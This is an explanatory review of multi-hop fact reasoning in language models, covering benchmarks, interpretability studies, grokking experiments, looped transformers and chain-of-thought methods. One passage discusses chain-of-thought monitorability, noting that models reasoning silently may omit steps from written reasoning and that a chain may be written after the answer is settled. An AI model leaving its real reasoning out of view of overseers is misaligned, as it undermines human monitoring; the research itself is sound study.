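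In one series of four questions, accuracy falls as the chain of facts gets longer. All four concern a city whose international airport is named after an inventor, and ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. They differ only in how they identify the city.

| How the question identifies the city | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
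| Belgrade, by name | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

The step counts include counting the letters, since the model has to do that before the last hop even though it isn't looking up a fact. With 50 answers to each of the four- and five-step versions, the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance. The fall from 62% to 20% is too big for that, even though the last version has only 20 answers. It is also surprising, because the only thing added is Einstein's birthplace, which Astra surely knows. Adding a step can apparently lower accuracy sharply even when the fact it requires is well known.

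Models may have reached some of these correct answers without completing every step. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model that has lost track of the chain could guess a light element and sometimes be right. Astra's score on the longest version is only 20%, so lucky guesses could make up a meaningful share of it. The tester also thinks Astra may skip a step on some questions, though probably not on most.

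Another question asks for a famous physicist whose first name starts like the word "rice", but describes rice only as the grain used to make sake. Astra was right every time, and Sol was never right. When the question referred to Japan by its flag and to sake as its national drink, Astra was still right every time, and Sol was right once in 20. Neither model ever decoded a sentence written in a cipher when given one worked example.

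According to the tester, Astra manages four or five hops even when some of the facts are fairly rare, while Sol managed two or three. He suspects that Astra's looped design explains part of the improvement. Claude models are hard to compare, partly because it is difficult to stop them from reasoning before they answer. The test does not cover newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable line.

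### When the prompt supplies the facts

Models handle longer chains when they don't have to recall the facts. In a test on the number-linked set, Opus 4.5 also received a table for each hop, listing for example every year and its Nobel laureate. With the questions and tables repeated, it got every two-hop and three-hop question right and more than 75% of the four-hop ones, on which it had been near chance from memory. The tables make the task close to pure text matching, since the model can find each answer by looking up an entry in the next table.

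GPT-6 Astra has since answered all 1,000 questions correctly on a task called n-hop lookup, which has chains of up to ten hops. GPT-5.5 got 63%. This task, too, almost certainly puts its tables in the prompt. Astra often makes mistakes on chains of four to six steps when it has to recall the facts, so a perfect score on ten recalled hops would be very hard to explain. The score is therefore good evidence that Astra can follow links between facts in its prompt, but little evidence of how well it would do from memory. The result may also not carry over to ordinary documents, where the relevant facts are not laid out in tables.

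Small models can fail even when the chain is short and the prompt contains every fact they need. In *Physics of Language Models*, 8-billion-parameter models mostly scored close to chance on a puzzle that runs roughly as follows. Three sentences give the birth years of three people, such as "Ann was born in 1987". Three more say that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model then has to complete "Bob was born in the year of". Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time.

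The study trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens of web text. Some were transformers and others used alternatives to attention that need less computation. None reliably beat guessing. The largest transformers reached about 50% when the prompt contained nothing else, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. Some of the same models matched or beat well-known models of their size on standard tests of knowledge and common sense, so a good score on such tests doesn't show that a model can combine two facts.

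This does not contradict Balesni and colleagues' finding that Llama 3 8B could combine facts in its prompt. Their model was trained on far more text than the 64 models and, unlike them, was further trained to follow instructions. They also report only that it did better than chance when the relevant facts were mixed with ten irrelevant pairs. It is safest to assume that this ability is patchy at 8 billion parameters, and to test a small model on the kind of question it will be used for.

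### Better text prediction and more latent reasoning

Multi-hop questions are one way to measure how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Another is the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human time, that it gets right half the time. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and others tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They prevented the models from writing any reasoning before the answer and estimated how long a person would need for each question.

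GPT-5.5's horizon without written steps was about three minutes. Across models, this horizon had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, though the plausible range is wide, from 167 to 691 days. An earlier study found a doubling time about half as long on software tasks where models could write out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the progress since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning.

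GPT-6 Astra then broke the trend. It was tested on 37 of the same sets of tasks and scored at least 98% on ten of them, which left too few hard questions to measure its limit. The raw data give a horizon of two and a half hours. Adding ten imaginary sets of longer tasks, and assuming that Astra would fail all of them, lowers the estimate to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the tasks it had mastered gives about nine minutes. The researchers' best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, but this depends heavily on the imaginary tasks, and one reader objected that Astra might well solve some real tasks of that length.

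However, a long horizon does not guarantee good multi-hop answers. The tester who wrote the question about Einstein's birthplace said a person who knew the relevant facts could answer it in under two minutes, but Astra got it wrong four times out of five. Chains of recalled facts seem unusually hard for models that answer immediately.

Two analyses from late 2026 connect this growing ability to how well a model predicts text. The usual measure of prediction is perplexity. If a text has N tokens, and the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came i-th, then

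perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other techniques harness this intelligence. Pachocki wants developers to publish their models' perplexity so that they can compare progress and agree on shared safety standards.

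OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that lower perplexity in the base model (the model before any further training) and some changes to the network's design improve reasoning without written steps. A few weeks later, in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the pseudonymous writer draganover gathered evidence that perplexity and this kind of reasoning are strongly correlated, and called on other developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI had done.

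A model that can combine several facts silently can leave those steps out of its written reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may not learn how the model reached its answer. OpenAI draws the same conclusion and expects models to become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent, though it says its measures only imperfectly reflect how well a person can monitor a model.

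The models in *Physics of Language Models* fit the pattern on a small scale. The standard 3-billion-parameter transformer had a perplexity of 11.45 on Wikipedia text and scored close to chance on the birth-year puzzle. The 8-billion-parameter one, trained on the same data, had a perplexity of 9.60, and transformers of that size reached about 50% on the puzzle's easiest version. But the larger model also has more layers and wider vectors, either of which might help it combine facts regardless of how well it predicts text. Comparisons between generations of commercial models have the same weakness, since developers usually change the size, data and design together. Lower perplexity is therefore a reason to retest a model on multi-hop questions, but a poor basis for estimating how many hops it can manage.

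## Why a model that knows both facts fails to combine them

A model can know who performed Imagine and whom John Lennon married, and still give the wrong answer when asked whom the performer of Imagine married. The cause seems to be where the network stores those facts and how it learned them. Researchers have studied this by examining the internals of existing models as they answer, and by training small models on invented facts, which lets them control the training data exactly.

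### Following a question through the layers

Biran and colleagues traced how six open models process questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". For each model, they compared questions it answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts. To exclude shortcuts, they also asked "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is", and dropped any question the model could answer in either shortened form.

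To see where a model identifies Lennon, they used Patchscopes, a method that turns one of the model's internal vectors into text. They copied the vector at a chosen token and layer, then pasted it over a placeholder at the end of another prompt, after descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. If the model continued by describing John Lennon, the copied vector must have held enough information to identify him.

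At the last token of "Imagine", this method recovered the bridge entity in 41 to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it answered correctly. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 9 on average when the model got the answer right. The answer first appeared around layer 14, at the last token of the whole question.

Information about Lennon therefore has to travel from "Imagine" to the end of the question. One test of this is attention knockout, which stops one token from reading another in chosen layers. If the answer changes, the blocked connection mattered. This test and two others detected the information moving in 71 to 97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers.

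By this account, the second hop can fail because the model identifies Lennon too late. When a question names Lennon, the early layers can look up his marriage. In the combined question, the later layers have to do it, and the model fails if they don't store the fact.

The timing of the bridge entity only modestly supports this account. In four of the six models, it appeared later on average in questions the model got wrong than in those it got right. The difference was largest in Llama 3 8B (layer 11.9 for wrong answers, 8.9 for right ones). In the other two models, it appeared slightly earlier in questions the model got wrong.

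### Sending a late result back to an early layer

A more direct test is back-patching. The researchers recorded the vector at a later layer, ran the same question again, and inserted the recorded vector at the same token in an earlier layer. The early layers could then work on a vector that already contained the results of later ones. This gives the model another chance to use the same layers, without adding facts or training.

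Back-patching corrected 32 to 66% of the models' wrong answers. In the Llama models, it worked more often at the last token of the question than at "Imagine", which suggests that these models failed more often at the second hop.

However, the researchers counted a success if any pair of layers gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs, and one with 80 layers has 3,160. Some successes may be luck, since the altered network gets hundreds of chances to produce the right name. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which pair to use. The percentages are therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of errors an extra pass could fix. Biran and colleagues present back-patching as an analysis tool and expect written steps to work far better for getting correct answers.

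### Longer questions don't always follow the same order

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that models generally work through the hops in layer order. They applied Patchscopes to questions of two to four hops in Llama 3 8B and an older open model, GPT-J 6B. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as Biran and colleagues had found, but on longer questions the answer often appeared as early as the bridge entities or earlier. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. GPT-J kept the expected order on four-hop questions, with the first bridge entity at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5.

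They suggest that the words at the end of a question can prompt plausible answers before the model has finished the earlier hops. If a question ends with "the official language of that country", for example, "English" is a reasonable guess whatever the country is. They compare this early signal to intuition because it may influence the model's final answer.

To test whether the early answer matters, they replaced internal values with ones from a run in which they had added noise to the question's subject. In GPT-J, doing this in the early layers at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than doing it at the subject. In Llama 3 8B it had much less effect. So the early answer seems to matter less in the model where the reversed order is clearest.

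The study also kept every question for which the model knew all the single facts and got the combined answer right. That rule doesn't exclude memorised links, which could make an answer appear before the bridge entity. The results are a good reason not to assume that a model works through a four-hop question one hop at a time in successive layers. They do little to weaken the "too late" account of two-hop questions, where the hops did occur in order.

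Liu and colleagues explain the failures differently. They found that when models knew all the facts but still answered wrongly, the early layers recalled facts from the later hops only weakly, and attention in the deeper layers often failed to make the answer stand out. Under both explanations, a model may not retrieve a fact inside a combined question even though it retrieves the same fact when asked directly.

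### Facts that the model has only seen alone

To find out why the later layers would lack a fact that the early layers have, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts linking 2,000 made-up items through 200 made-up relations. The model saw every fact on its own. It also saw two-hop questions with their answers, but the researchers built these from only 38,000 of the facts, referred to here as practised facts. The other 2,000 are referred to as isolated facts.

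The model memorised its training data, both single facts and two-hop answers, after about 14,000 training steps. At that point it could answer at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions built from practised facts. With about 50 times as much training, it answered almost all of them. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. On questions built from isolated facts, the model had not improved after two million steps.

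Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much the network has to store. Training included about 7.2 two-hop questions for every practised fact. A model can memorise all the answers separately, or it can store each fact at most twice, once in the lower layers for first hops and once in the upper layers for second hops:

memorising: 38,000 + 7.2 × 38,000 = 311,600 items
combining: at most 2 × 38,000 = 76,000 items

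Memorising is quicker to learn, but training also penalises large weights, which gradually favours the more efficient solution. Consistent with this explanation, the change came sooner when the penalty was stronger or when there were more two-hop questions per fact. With 18 questions per fact, the model answered 96.7% of the new questions before it had finished memorising the training data. Adding more items and facts in the same proportion did not make the change come sooner.

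The explanation also accounts for the failure on isolated facts. Training favors storing a second copy of a fact in the upper layers only if the fact is used as the second hop of some training question. An isolated fact is never used this way, so it stays in the lower layers, where the model can't retrieve it for the second hop.

The same kind of model did learn to compare two items, for example to tell which of two people is younger, even when both facts were isolated. In a comparison, the model doesn't need one fact to find the other, so its lower layers can look up both at the same time. This would help explain Greenblatt's finding that models were better at adding two recalled numbers than at using one fact to find the next.

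### Looking up an answer and passing it on

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the two facts in a test question were either both practised or both isolated. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of invented data in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, but also paired practised facts with isolated ones to show which hop causes the failure. Their eight-layer model learned to answer new questions when the second fact was practised, even if the first was isolated. When the second fact was isolated, it got almost none right, however well it had practised the first.

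They then checked whether the model represents an item the same way whichever fact leads to it. In a two-hop question that goes through the item, they replaced its vector at layer 5 with the vector produced by a different fact that leads to the same item. Early in training this usually made the answer wrong, but later the model still answered correctly. The swap began to work with vectors from practised facts at about the time the model began to answer new questions made of two practised facts. It began to work with vectors from isolated facts later, just as accuracy rose on questions with an isolated first fact. Replacing the original vector with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model was using that vector.

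The first hop was therefore working, so the problem had to be in the second. The researchers suspected that training on single facts teaches the upper layers the wrong task. When the model learns a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into an output token, but a two-hop question requires the upper layers to look up the second fact.

They tested this by seeing how simple the work of the upper layers was. If those layers only translate, then one fixed matrix W, the same for every question, should be able to do their job:

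final vector ≈ W × vector at layer 5

For single facts, this was almost exactly true on examples not used to find W. For two-hop questions, the fit was clearly worse. The two also differed under attention knockout, where stopping the last token from reading the earlier item in layers 6 to 8 hardly affected accuracy on single facts but reduced it to nearly zero on two-hop questions.

This could also explain why the models Balesni and colleagues tested failed to combine two invented facts but sometimes combined an invented first fact with a real second one. The models had probably seen the real facts, such as who created the Scala programming language, inside longer inferences during their original training, but they had seen the invented ones only as plain statements. The same idea may explain why the models that Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested did so much better when the bridge entity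 was a country than when it was a year. Ordinary text often mentions the capital or language of someone's home country, but rarely who won a Nobel Prize in the year someone was born.

### Too few combined facts in the training data

If models need to practise combining facts, ordinary text may not give them enough practice. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found only about 0.5 two-hop examples per single fact in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. They put the ratio at which small models start to combine practised facts at about 5.4. Adding links to raise the ratio to 6.25 made the model succeed on practised facts, but not on isolated ones. The 0.5 figure describes one set of questions, not the web, so it is weak evidence about the text that commercial models learn from.

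Karmim and colleagues also blame training data, which fits their finding that larger versions of GPT-2 did no better on two-hop questions.

How developers arrange training documents may also matter. They usually pack several documents into one long training sequence to avoid wasting space, and often stop tokens in one document from attending to another. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) instead packed related Wikipedia articles together and let tokens attend across them. They trained three small models further this way, then tested them on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA questions without supplying the articles.

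With one article per training sequence, Google's Gemma 2 2B answered 58.6% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. With four it scored 64.6%, but with ten only 57.7%. Most or all of the gain from packing several articles into a sequence disappeared when the researchers stopped the model from reading across articles. When they kept the same articles together throughout training, accuracy fell below the level for separate articles. The model seems to need to see each article alongside different ones during training.

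Despite the study's title, the models were not doing latent reasoning in the sense used here, because they wrote out the articles they recalled before answering. Part of the benefit was better recall. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the share of correctly chosen articles whose content Gemma got wrong fell from 9.2% to 1.3% with four articles per sequence. The researchers grouped the articles using lists that come with each question, which developers don't have for ordinary web text. Training levelled off after about 2.8 million documents with four articles packed together, compared with 1.6 million without packing.

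### Why meaningless filler helps

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, used two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, to study why filler tokens such as dots or numbers raise some models' scores. One task asked for the last letter of the capital of an Indian state, so the model had to find the city first. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score on such letter questions from 61% to 70%. Dots, numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences worked less well. Filler before the question didn't help, as expected, since a token can only read what comes before it.

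With filler in place, the final token attended much less to the question and more to the filler, and the filler tokens attended to the question. The researchers examined what information the filler tokens held using the logit lens, which reads next-token probabilities from a middle layer, as Yang and colleagues did with LLaMA-2. On questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, the first number appeared at the early filler tokens, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer.

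When the model got a sum wrong, both numbers were still present but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

The researchers also showed that the model's answer depends on what it stores at the filler tokens. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and replaced what the model had stored at the filler tokens of one question with what it had stored for the other. With 100 dots as filler, the model then gave the other question's answer 13% of the time. In many other cases, that answer became much more likely but was still not the model's top answer.

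Filler gives the model more places to look things up and combine them, but it can't solve the "too late" problem by taking "John Lennon" from a late layer back to an early one. A vector in one layer can draw only on the layers below it, at its own token or earlier ones, so information that passes through a hundred dots still goes up the same stack of layers once. This fits Brauer and colleagues' readings, in which the intermediate results in a system of equations appeared in the same order through the layers with or without filler, but were spread over more tokens with it. When the model wrote out its steps, each result instead appeared just before the place where the model wrote it.

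### Going through the same layers again

A looped transformer can take a result back to the early layers. If F stands for a whole stack of layers, an ordinary transformer computes F(h) from its input vectors h, and a looped one computes

F(F(h))

with the same weights in both passes, and sometimes with more than two. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs 22 layers twice. This makes it 44 layers deep while it stores the weights of only 22, although it needs about as much computation as a model with 44 different layers. Researchers proposed the basic idea in 2018.

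In the case that Balesni and colleagues describe, the performer is stored in layer 20 and the spouse in layer 10. The first pass finds Lennon, and the second goes through layer 10 again. But for the layers to use the output of the first pass, its vector for Lennon has to resemble the one they receive when the question names him.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by making the top four layers of their model share weights with the bottom four. They measured the cosine similarity between the vector for a bridge entity after layer 5, the first layer of the second pass, and the vector for the same entity after layer 1 when the question named it. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. It was about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the one with shared layers, which was also more accurate.

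| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Shared layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | about 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | about 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | about 0% | 84% |

The paper also reports lower figures for the model with shared layers, about 80% when only the first fact was isolated and 60% when both were. The difference may come from the number of layers, since deeper looped models did better and one with four layers got about 10% on the hardest questions. On real facts from Wikidata, a public database, models with shared layers scored 74 to 79% when only the second fact was isolated and 62 to 66% when both were. The researchers had to use an unusually dense part of the database, built around 100 well-connected people, to get enough two-hop examples.

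They also found a fix that doesn't change the network's architecture. They trained the upper layers further on the isolated facts, presenting each fact as the internal vectors these layers receive during a second hop. This substantially improved accuracy on the questions the model had failed, without any new two-hop examples. The fix requires an extra stage of training, but its success is good evidence that the upper layers were the weak point.

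Sharing layers does not let a model combine every new fact with others. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with shared layers until they could combine facts, then taught them 2,000 new ones. The models could often use a new fact as the first hop straight away. When the second hop needed a new fact, they identified the bridge entity but failed to reach the answer, unless they had much more training or saw examples that combined the new facts. This suggests that if a company adds its records to a model through extra training, sharing layers alone won't let the model use those records at every hop.

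The same study shows that a model can answer unseen questions correctly without learning a general way to combine facts. In one version of the training, the model got extra practice with the 2,000 isolated facts, but only as second hops. It learned to answer the test questions well, but the bridge entity didn't appear in its middle layers, and it couldn't combine facts that it learned afterwards.

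### Does looping explain GPT-6 Astra?

The technology publication The Information claimed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra loops. According to the online post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, The Information's report likened OpenAI's method to an earlier research model with 3.5 billion parameters, which runs two opening layers, then four shared layers repeatedly, then two closing layers.

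OpenAI has confirmed less than this. In the reply that Fortune reported, the company said it had limited its looping, which implies that it uses some. Pachocki doesn't mention looping in a statement that Raschka quotes, but puts the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current leading models "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra loops, but points out that the statement would also fit a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4.

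Subramani suspects that looping explains part of Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. The small-model experiments give a reason to think so, because a second pass should help particularly with chains of recalled facts. The size of the jump, from two or three hops to four or five, is also plausible, since a second pass could allow about twice as many hops.

Raschka attributes Astra's success mainly to better training methods and data, and thinks looping may have helped a little. In one comparison he describes, looped models needed about 7 to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well. This modest gain is in general text prediction, not in chaining recalled facts. Another study he cites found that looping hardly changed how much a model could memorise but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics problems, which are closer to what Subramani tested.

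Models had also become several times better at two-hop questions between 2023 and 2025, before anyone reported on Astra's design, so training alone may account for much of the improvement. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how Astra's depth compares with Sol's, and the company probably changed the data and training along with the architecture. Looping is a plausible partial cause of Astra's longer chains, but the public evidence can't separate its effect from those of depth, data and training.

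## Having the model write out its steps

A looped transformer sends the result of the first hop back to its early layers. An ordinary transformer can get much the same benefit by writing the result down, because once "John Lennon" is in the text, the model has only a one-hop question left to answer.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that writing the name also avoids a mismatch inside the network. A model trained on who performed "Imagine" learns to produce "John Lennon" as an output. To answer the combined question without writing out its steps, it has to use its internal representation of the name as the input to a second lookup, and a vector suited to producing a name may be poorly suited to looking up facts about it. When the model writes the name, it can read it back as ordinary input tokens.

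Models need training to write out their steps well, though. When the researchers taught Llama 3 8B their invented facts without training examples with written steps, it still recalled the single facts but did much worse on two-hop questions, even when it was allowed to write out its reasoning.

### What a fixed number of layers can't do

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how written steps change what a transformer can compute. If f(x) is the token that the network produces after reading the text x, then

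f⁰(x) = x
fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) followed by f(fᵏ(x))

Each token the model writes gives it another full pass over all the text so far. The number of layers stays fixed, while the input can grow without limit.

| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that simple circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Slightly more, but no known problem where this helps |
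| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can, such as tracking a state through a long list of changes |
| About n² | Whether one-way links lead from one point to another |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Following one-way links is multi-hop inference with no limit on the number of hops, as when deciding from a list of shareholdings whether one company ultimately controls another. If standard conjectures about computation hold, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for lists of every length without writing out intermediate steps. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Li and colleagues that written steps let a network of fixed depth solve serial problems that would otherwise need more layers as the problems grew.

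These theorems have little bearing on two-hop questions, which a model can answer in a single pass if the facts are in suitable layers. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, and the proofs for longer chains assume a slightly modified transformer. Balesni and colleagues doubt that the limits matter much in practice for networks with over a hundred layers.

### Three procedures

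For plain chain of thought, an instruction such as "Answer the following question step by step" is enough. A model might then write:

> The performer of Imagine is John Lennon. John Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. The answer is Yoko Ono.

Reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before replying, do this without the instruction.

Press and colleagues proposed self-ask in the paper that introduced the compositionality gap. The prompt includes a few solved examples in a fixed format, and the model copies the format for the new question:

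A model can answer a multi-hop question by writing out follow-up questions and answering them in turn. For example, to name the spouse of the person who performed "Imagine", it first writes "Who performed Imagine?" and answers "John Lennon". It then writes "Who was John Lennon's spouse?" and answers "Yoko Ono", which is the final answer.

Because of the fixed labels, a program can easily find each follow-up question, send it to a search engine and paste in the result. Press and colleagues found that plain chain of thought narrowed the gap, self-ask improved on chain of thought, and adding a search engine helped further.

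Decomposition splits the question before answering any of it. The MuSiQue question about Namibia becomes:

> 1. Who was the first president of Namibia?
> 2. Who succeeded [answer 1]?

The model answers "Sam Nujoma" to the first sub-question. A program inserts the name into the second, and the model answers "Hifikepunye Pohamba". *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses this procedure to produce training examples from MuSiQue. At the last step, the prompt repeats the original question and gives the completed final sub-question as a hint. A filter rejects any chain with an answer that is empty, too long, or absent from both the question and its paragraphs. It catches invented names, but not a wrong name that appears in one of the paragraphs.

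Planned sub-questions may not fit the answers to earlier ones. For example, a question about someone's spouse no longer applies if the first answer is a band. The system in *SEARCH-R* (2026) therefore decides before each sub-question whether to reword it, then searches and answers.

Splitting a question among several model calls does not always help. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared this approach with a single chain of reasoning, giving both the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes before its reply. In the split version, a planner divided the question into ordered steps, separate calls each handled one step and passed a message on, and a last call wrote the answer. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single chain averaged 41.8% across four models and two sets of questions, and the split version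 averaged 37.9%. Nearly half of the difference came from one model, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. Gemini 2.5 Pro was only about a point better with a single chain.

Their explanation is that messages lose information. If Y is the right answer, C the full text available to the single chain, and M the messages that a split system makes from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The inequality describes an ideal reader, though, and real models can lose their way in a long or messy text. When the researchers replaced 70% of the text with random tokens, the split version did better.

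### What written steps gain

Writing out the steps helps most when the model knows every fact and only has to chain them. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered over 95% of the number-linked questions at each length from two to four hops when it could reason in writing. When it had to answer immediately, it got fewer than a third of even the two-hop questions right.

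Khandelwal and Pavlick compared reasoning models with models of the same generation that answer immediately. The compositionality gap was 31% for DeepSeek R1 versus 41% for DeepSeek V3, and 18% for o4-mini versus 49% for GPT-4o. The reasoning models were also trained differently, so the written steps may not account for the whole difference.

*Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison using ChemComp, a set of 1,188 chemistry questions built from the introductions of recent research papers. GPT-4o extracted relations between substances, and a program linked them into paths in which every link came from a different text. OpenAI's o3-mini then turned each path into a question of one to four hops, and about a quarter of the questions need only one. One two-hop question asks which process uses the simplest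 carboxylic acid, a product of carbon dioxide, in place of carbon monoxide gas. The unnamed acid is formic acid, and the answer is carbonylation.

Each model answered once from memory and once with the text for every hop, without irrelevant passages.

| Model | Without source text | With source text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering at once | 32.3% | 56.3% |
| Mistral Large, answering at once | 32.3% | 72.6% |
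| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answering at once | 37.5% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 39.8% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek R1, with thinking | 39.0% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5, with thinking | 45.1% | 71.7% |

Giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet the source text raised its score by more than 30 points, while thinking raised it by about 2 points without the text and 5 with it. Thinking used about 1,800 output tokens per question without the text and 750 with it, compared with 30 for an immediate answer. Many errors without the text probably came from missing facts. When models had the text, they could often connect the facts directly, and Mistral Large, without writing any steps, did nearly as well as the best reasoning model.

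On 50 of the harder questions that models got wrong, the model picked the wrong item from the text in 61% of cases. In the other 39%, it gave an answer that was not in the text, apparently from memory.

Some of the errors are probably due to flawed questions. Chemists rejected 10% of a sample of 120 questions, mostly because several answers were valid and the marking accepts only one. But the researchers also removed questions that every model got wrong, which raises all the scores a little. Newer models may do better than the ones tested, the latest of which is GPT-5.

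In Tran and Kiela's single-chain test, Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 41% of four-hop MuSiQue questions right with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, and 70% on FRAMES, another multi-hop set, with a limit of 2,000. Averaged across models and question sets, accuracy rose from 29% with a limit of 100 tokens to 42% with 1,000, then barely changed up to 10,000. Longer thinking could still help, because models often stopped well short of the limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged fewer than 300 tokens with a limit of 1,000.

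*Track, Rank, Crack* (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on four-hop MuSiQue questions with the necessary paragraphs mixed with irrelevant ones. The model scored 50.3 on F1 with ReAct, a common method that alternates written reasoning with actions such as searching. A system that stores confirmed facts scored 11.9 points higher with the same model. Opus 4.5's near-perfect score on number-linked questions is therefore a poor guide to questions whose facts are scattered through documents.

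### How errors add up

If an answer depends on n steps, and the model gets each one right with probability p regardless of the others, then

P(every step right) = pⁿ

A small difference in accuracy per step matters a great deal in a long chain. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, it gets ten dependent steps all right about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). At 95% per step, it does so about 60% of the time. The chance of getting every step right drops below half at 35 steps with 98% accuracy, and at 14 steps with 95%.

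The formula treats every mistake as final, so it overstates the failure rate of a model that corrects itself. If a model is right on 95% of steps and corrects half of its mistakes, its effective accuracy per step is 97.5%, and ten steps succeed 78% of the time instead of 60%. Tran and Kiela saw signs of such corrections in the reasoning behind right answers, where models often went back over an earlier step or checked a candidate answer against the question.

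The formula also overestimates failure when there is more than one route to the answer. Given the source text, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking got 80% of ChemComp's one-hop questions right. The formula therefore predicts 0.8⁴, or 41%, for four hops, but the model scored 68%. A longer question may contain enough clues to identify the answer without every hop. If some one-hop errors come from ambiguous questions or strict marking, they also shouldn't multiply with each extra hop.

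The formula understates failure when p is set too high, which is likely if testers check each step in isolation. Suppose a model is asked which city the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" was born in, and writes that John Lennon's wife was Cynthia and that Cynthia was born in Blackpool. Each statement is true and would pass a fact check, but the question means Yoko Ono, who was born in Tokyo. Nothing later in the chain looks wrong, so the model is unlikely to go back and correct the mistake.

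Steps may also be harder within a chain than alone. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single number-linked questions correctly, so the formula predicts at least 98.8% for chains of up to four hops (0.997⁴). The model got 96.8%, making more than twice the predicted number of errors. Greenblatt inspected the errors and judged them to be real mistakes by the model.

### How written chains go wrong

A chain can fail in several ways, and some are much easier to spot than others. The examples here are invented.

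| What goes wrong | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact | "The first president of Namibia was Hifikepunye Pohamba." | Look up the sentence on its own |
| A skipped premise | "V weighs 19 tonnes and the limit is 18, so V may not cross." | Compare the chain with all the facts supplied, which here include an exception for fire engines |
| A right answer from wrong steps | "Ringo Starr performed Imagine, and his spouse was Yoko Ono." | Mark the steps as well as the answer |
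| Steps written after the answer was settled | A flawless chain about Lennon and Ono from a model that had memorised the link | Change a step and see whether the answer changes |

Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, compared the hops in 1,080 answers from six reasoning models with the hops each question required. The most common fault was taking too many hops. On four-hop questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet put irrelevant hops before or among the necessary ones 45% of the time. Answers with these detours were wrong more often than answers with irrelevant hops added at the end, though hard questions may cause both the detours and the wrong answers.

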